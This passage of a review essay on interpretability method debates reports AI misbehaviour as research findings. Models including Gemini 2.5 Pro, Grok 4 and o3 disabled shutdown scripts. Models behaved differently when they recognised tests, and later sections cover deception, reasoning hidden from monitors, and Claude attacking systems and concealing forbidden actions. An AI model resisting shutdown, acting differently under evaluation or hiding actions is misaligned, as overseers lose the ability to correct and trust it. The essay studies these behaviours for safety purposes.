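2. Change "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run both versions through the reconstructor and subtract the original result from the edited one, which gives a difference Δ.
4. Replace h with h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength, and let the model answer.

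If the description is right, the model should now have less reason to choose an even number. It gave odd numbers much more often than before the edit, and more often than with a random vector of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably did more than promote particular words. An earlier test was weaker in this respect because the edited text contained the new rhyme word. The team changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", and about half of the new lines ended accordingly.

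The reward experiment was a toy case that depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but it might represent a belief about the reward, the instructions themselves, or a tendency towards certain answers. A sharper test would be to add the same vector to a prompt that rewards odd numbers and asks for an even one. The model should move towards even numbers if the vector represents a penalty, but keep giving odd numbers if it represents a tendency to answer with them.

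Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine for individual clauses. If editing a clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies. They point out that auditors most need this for hidden objectives and deception, where there is no known answer to compare against in a production model. An intervention can work without one if the description is specific enough to predict a change in behaviour.

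### More than behaviour, less than a mechanism

These tools can distinguish between explanations that fit the same output. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. It might have planned to deceive the user, or it might have relied on an answer it had already worked out. The descriptions supported the second explanation because they mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. This suggested what to look for in an attribution graph, which showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result.

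The descriptions themselves do not provide that second kind of evidence. In the spider example, the lens shows an intermediate result, and the swap shows that the answer depends on it. Neither shows which parts of the network get from webs to a spider, or from a spider to eight legs. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls finding intermediate results "variable" interpretability, as opposed to "algorithm" interpretability. Similarly, Barez and colleagues discuss the Jacobian lens and trained verbalisers separately from circuits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

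An account of this kind may be enough to direct an investigation, and Anthropic plans to use the autoencoders in future checks before release. But such an account is much weaker evidence that something is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in a model may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods that examine the model's internals can detect it.

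## Whether mechanistic explanation is being attempted too early

Auditors find tools that put activations into words useful, even though these tools leave out the mechanism. Some researchers think the search for mechanisms in large models has started too soon, because nobody has described well enough what those models do. Explaining a behaviour by a model's internal parts before describing it properly is called premature reduction. If this criticism is right, better tools for looking inside a model will not help much, because researchers will still be unsure what they are trying to explain.

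### Cataloguing behaviour first

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues for studying behaviour before mechanism, using an imaginary model called the Newformer. The Newformer outperforms every transformer on most benchmarks, but it has no attention, and some of its parts don't allow gradients. It costs too much for anyone to train again, and smaller versions lack its interesting behaviours. Researchers could not look for induction heads, because it has no attention heads. They could still test whether it repeats phrases more often than its training data do, how many examples it needs to pick up a task from a prompt, and whether it tends to copy its input when asked to paraphrase.

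Something similar has happened before. Many language models were recurrent networks until transformers replaced them, and researchers had developed ways to visualise the gates that control a recurrent network's memory. Transformers have no such gates, so these methods were useless for the new models. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the field moved on without having a theory of how the older models worked.

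However, nearly all language models are still transformers nine years after the design appeared, so tools for studying attention heads have lasted longer than the Newformer thought experiment suggests. Probing, ablation and steering need only activations, which any neural network has. The same mechanism can also appear in more than one architecture. For example, the trigonometric method for modular addition also appeared in an image-generating network.

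The rest of the case applies to transformers too. Without a catalogue of behaviours, a researcher who finds a pattern inside a network can't tell whether it matters. Several teams noticed that the vectors in large language models tend to point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly, a property called anisotropy. They took it for a defect and tried to correct it, although they had not connected it to anything the models did badly. Later studies suggested that anisotropy may not limit what a model can express and may even help.

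Research on how transformers copy text went better. In 2019, Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed that transformers copy from earlier text, which gave other researchers something to look for inside the models. Those researchers first found heads that copy, and then induction heads. Work on emergent misalignment also began with tests of behaviour and then moved to features inside the model.

Holtzman and colleagues are almost as critical of benchmarks as of interpretability. A model's score for summarising articles may rise because it has learned to copy unfamiliar names, but nobody could tell that from the score. People also couldn't have learned from a benchmark that GPT-2 writes a summary if "TL;DR" follows an article. They discovered this by reading what the model wrote, and only then measured it.

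### How much a description explains

To make "behaviour" precise, Holtzman and colleagues treat a model M as a function that takes an input and some randomness and returns an output. A behaviour B is a function that takes the same input and returns a feature of the output, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. Its explanatory value is the information it provides about what the model will write:

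I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H(M) is the entropy of the model's output (the uncertainty about it, in bits), and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows B.

Take a toy model that always writes one of four words, each equally often over some set of prompts. Then H(M) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Let B be the copying rule, which names the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Suppose the rule names all four words equally often, and the model writes the named word 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. This gives

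H(M | B) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits

so I(M; B) is about 0.64 bits. The rule is right seven times out of ten, yet it removes only about a third of the uncertainty.

The result depends on which prompts are used. Holtzman and colleagues use the term "mechanistic distribution" for the case where every possible input is equally likely, since full reverse engineering would have to cover all of them. Most of these inputs are gibberish, so a rule that relies on grammar or meaning would probably do badly on them.

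A high score is not enough either. If a model involves no randomness, the model itself counts as a behaviour that predicts every output perfectly and explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the behaviour that minimises

|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write B down, and α sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. If the copying rule takes 100 bits to write down, it is worth having once α exceeds about 156, because it saves 0.64 bits for each unit of α. This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

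These formulas don't require B to come from black-box research. A circuit that implies a rule for predicting outputs from inputs can also be scored, and an evaluator could measure how much predictive information, in bits, it adds to the best behavioural rule. However, the measure doesn't count knowledge of which part of a network to change, which is one of the main reasons people want a mechanism.

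### Whether behaviour and mechanism compete

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the opposition between mechanistic and behavioural approaches is "at best, misleading". Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Specifying a mechanism therefore requires saying what it produces, and the search for one typically begins with a careful description of that phenomenon. Ablation and patching already depend on behaviour, since researchers judge a component by how changing it affects the output.

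Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers to make fuller use of behaviour, by mapping odd results in edge cases and looking for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) gives a good example. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. A general procedure should work about equally well for any shift, so the failures are evidence against GPT-4 using one, even before anyone has looked inside the model.

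This reply shows that the two approaches need not be rivals, but anyone who makes it accepts much of what Holtzman and colleagues said about order. If mechanism research starts from a well-described phenomenon, critics can fairly ask whether a given phenomenon is well described yet. "Planning" was not well described until Hanna and Ameisen separated forward from backward planning and found models that clearly did only the first.

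Researchers can't always describe a behaviour before looking inside the model, though, because looking inside also reveals new behaviours to study, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of an addition unit to predict publication dates. They can alternate between the two as long as they describe each new behaviour properly before claiming to have explained it.

### Prompting as an experiment

Holtzman and Tan defend the behavioural side more aggressively. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets the best result, from prompt science, which uses inputs to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs. Prompt science can be exploratory, or it can test a hypothesis by changing one aspect of a prompt and keeping the rest fixed. Its claims are falsifiable, since anyone can check, for example, whether adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's accuracy in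 mathematics.

They argue that this kind of work has produced most of the important discoveries about language models. By prompting models, researchers found that they can learn a task from examples in the prompt and often reason better when they write out the steps. They think interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already had. That was a reasonable complaint about much of the early work, but it fits less well with the study of how Claude writes rhymes, where Anthropic's researchers expected to find that the model didn't plan ahead and found that it did.

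A common objection to prompting is that tiny changes in wording can change a model's answer. Holtzman and Tan see this sensitivity as useful data. A comma that seems meaningless to a person may have correlated with correct answers in the training text, and a careful experiment can show that the model responds to it. This reply works well for investigating what affects a model, but less well for predicting the model's behaviour in use, because a result obtained with one wording may not hold for the next.

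Google DeepMind's interpretability team used prompting to investigate apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working on mathematics problems in a computer terminal and was told that requesting the next problem would cause it to be shut down before it had finished. It could see the shutdown script and was able to disable it. It sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

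Google DeepMind's researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about what to prioritize. It could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, and it sometimes chose to finish the problems. When the researchers changed the instructions to state that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They ended their investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

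The experiment shows that the resistance depended on unclear priorities. It does not rule out a weak preference for staying on, because a sufficiently firm instruction might override that too. The explanation also may not fully extend to other models. Palisade Research, which designed the original test, reported later in 2025 that Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown under clearer instructions, and concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. That doesn't contradict the result for Gemini, but someone who had tested only Gemini might have dismissed the behaviour in every model.

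### What outputs cannot settle

Holtzman and Tan also claim that language models are easier to study than people because they have no observer effects. This is partly right, because a researcher can rerun the same model with no memory of the previous experiment. But a model can react to signs in the prompt that someone is testing it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, some misbehaviour appeared that ordinary testing had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. A tester can make the scenarios more realistic, but will have trouble knowing from outputs alone when they are realistic enough.

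Rare failures are a problem even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it passes all of a million random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million, because a higher rate would very probably have produced a failure. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily. ARC plans to build estimators for such rare failures, and Winer hopes that developers could then train a model to reduce its estimated failure rate. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a trained language model.

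The shutdown experiment also relied on written reasoning that gave the researchers the right idea, but such reasoning may not remain as helpful. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the UK's AI Security Institute, cautions that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. These points show that a more complete catalogue of outputs would leave some important questions open, but not that mechanistic explanations are ready.

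### The parallel with neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued that researchers in their field had become absorbed in recording and disabling neurons and were neglecting the behaviour this work was supposed to explain. One of their examples was slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. A behavioural experiment had found that patients could move as fast and as accurately as other people but were less inclined to, as if they were more averse to the effort. A neural explanation therefore had to account for a reluctance to move fast rather than an inability.

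The same year, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that people already understood, a microprocessor from early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled the transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for only one of the games. Each of these performs a simple operation that one game happens to need and the others don't, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might, would misdescribe what it does.

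Holtzman and Tan cite Jonas and Kording's study in support of exploring a system through its inputs, but it only partly supports that approach. Jonas and Kording knew which games the chip was running. They lacked the intermediate description, in which a processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, and watching the chip run more Donkey Kong would not easily have supplied it. The study is better evidence against naming a part after whatever fails when someone removes it, a mistake circuit researchers risk making whenever they ablate a component on a single task.

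Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use the parallel with cognitive neuroscience both to criticise interpretability and to defend it. They criticise many studies for finding where something happens and calling that a mechanism, without saying what the component does. For instance, researchers had traced factual recall in a GPT model to MLPs in the middle layers, but later work found that intervening there was not necessarily an effective way to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the original account was wrong about what the MLPs do because nobody had spelled out the steps that produce the answer.

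To avoid attempting mechanistic explanation too early, some researchers recommend using the levels of analysis that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain in 1976. The computational level describes what a system does and why, the algorithmic level describes how it does it, and the implementation level describes which physical parts carry out the steps. Findings at one level narrow the search at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood each part's contribution much better once someone had proposed a sequence of computations. Efforts to map all the brain's connections first and then derive explanations from the map disappointed many people who had expected them to explain thought.

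For modular addition, researchers can explain a network at every level: the arithmetic it performs, the circles it uses to represent numbers, and the weights that implement the computation. But for many abilities of language models, they can't even describe what is being computed. Holtzman and colleagues argue that if every company released all its models tomorrow, researchers could look up how large ChatGPT is but would still struggle to explain how it writes a short story, because nobody has a good account of how anyone or anything writes one. Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers needn't wait for such an account, since a partial account at one level can guide work at another, and researchers can use the results to correct it.

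### Complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the mechanistic approach itself as well as its timing. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision in terms of individual neurons. A driver often can't say why they chose a particular parking space, because countless small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could understand.

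They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that does the same thing. A shorter description must therefore leave something out, often the unusual cases where no simple rule works and where safety failures are likely.

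Williams and colleagues answer the first argument by arguing that mechanisms can be described at different levels. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both are equally mechanistic. On this view, a weather front can be part of a mechanism just as a molecule can, and interpretability researchers can choose whatever parts let them predict and intervene. They also need not worry if two sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a model into coarser and finer features, since there may be no single correct division.

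Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal fits this reply quite well. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, as steering does. This requires access to the model's internals, so they agree with circuit researchers about looking inside the model but disagree about which parts to study.

The argument from size is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, which about a hundred neurons control. Losing unusual cases is a problem for every kind of summary, including a list of behaviours or a direction in the model's activations that represents honesty. The problem is most serious for claims that a model never does something, because one rare exception refutes them.

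Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, listing methods that attracted excitement and then ran into trouble. One method mapped the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, but in one test the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh now, because Anthropic has since used methods that examine a model's internals to show that test awareness affected Sonnet 4.5, and to track down mismatched training examples that made Claude answer in the wrong language. But neither result needed a circuit, so their judgement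 has held up better for full mechanistic explanation than for the study of model internals in general.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, sets of heads that could be the circuit for a task. The number of candidates does not prove that the search is hard, since a clever method may avoid checking most of them, just as a sorting algorithm can sort a list without trying every possible order.

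In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for a circuit in a multilayer perceptron are intractable, including the search for a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on just one input. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no method can solve every case of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many remain hard even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer, or if certain features of the network or the circuit are small.

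These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to analyse. Researchers could also train networks to be easier to analyse, such as transformers with few connections. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a circuit that does the task and contains at least one part it can't do without. A researcher can remove parts one by one until the task fails, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain many useless parts, but the researcher knows one place where an intervention would work.

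The proofs mean that no fast general-purpose method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network, so researchers have to say which weaker result they are settling for. The proofs don't show that circuit research is premature. Behavioural research has no advantage when the question covers all inputs, because checking every input to a language model is also infeasible.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

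These disagreements affect what interpretability teams choose to work on. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team is disappointed with progress on the more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Recent models are even harder to explain because they write long chains of reasoning, sample their words at random and use tools over many turns, whereas most circuit methods explain a single step.

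The team also sees better research opportunities than it used to, because current models show deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested, which researchers can study directly. The team asks its members to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for safety, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

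The team came to want practical tasks through its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active units. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered, since a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and a slightly smaller error had no clear meaning. The researchers learned more when they tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task.

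A project can start without a proxy task. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, working with the team, began by comparing a reasoning model's predictions with those of the base model it came from. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. If the text already contained "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that the base model could backtrack but did not do so at the right points. To test this, they generated the answers with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

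This is an explanation of a behaviour, with a prediction that could have failed, though it doesn't identify a circuit for backtracking. It would satisfy much of what Holtzman and colleagues ask for, because it began with a pattern in the models' outputs.

### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

Critics often complain that researchers can succeed at a proxy task with a narrow result that leaves the underlying question unanswered. The DeepMind team partly agrees. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which success at the task could fail to serve the real goal, and to change the task when it finds them. It also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance when researchers have to find the smallest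 change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving.

The DeepMind team's account of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic offers evidence for the complaint. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One project his group supervised started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. It was only then that they arrived at practical tests, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team thinks the researchers might have got nowhere if they had started with a proxy task. It still advises most researchers to set a time limit on such exploration, because few have the Anthropic group's early access to new models.

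The test-awareness experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows another danger. If the researchers had searched for the vector that raised misbehaviour most, they could have found one that simply made the model behave badly. They had to aim to suppress the model's recognition of tests, then observe how often it misbehaved.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on transformers with few connections, defended the goal of complete understanding in the same month. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and together they can give a misleading picture. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks seeing the internal state matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming.

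Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning in future models, while someone who knows why it works has a better chance of seeing the failure coming. He disputes that ambitious research lacks feedback, since researchers can measure whether their circuits are becoming smaller and more faithful, and he thinks they are.

The DeepMind team would reply that smaller and more faithful circuits are worth pursuing if they eventually help with something, and that it wants to judge ambitious research by whether it helps. The team does not rule out success, but it wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five. Someone who expects more time has less reason to abandon a slow programme. Gao's argument about future models is strong if complete understanding comes before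 those models, but is little help if understanding comes later. So far, the circuits he points to come from small models trained to be easy to explain.

Others, including Cammarata, have since become more hopeful about the ambitious programme. If networks' own neurons are as readable as he thinks, one of the obstacles DeepMind lists would be smaller.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of complete understanding, announced on 3 December 2026 that its priorities had changed too. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be a full account of how models work, built by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic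 research, studying what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while methods that translate activations into text are improving. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these methods, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Lindsey's other reasons concern the limits of black-box methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, reading a model's outputs will reveal less of how it reached them. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly, and wants to find out how well they work.

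The announcement partly supports the view that mechanistic explanation was premature, since the team no longer treats a complete account as its main goal. But the team moved towards internal monitoring partly because it expects behavioural evidence to get worse. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to study outputs first and internals later, because a catalogue of outputs can't include reasoning that models no longer write down.

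The team also investigates real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation led it to act. They start with an observed event, so they know what needs explaining, but they may still have to vary the circumstances and run the model again to find out whether the event was an accident or part of a wider pattern.
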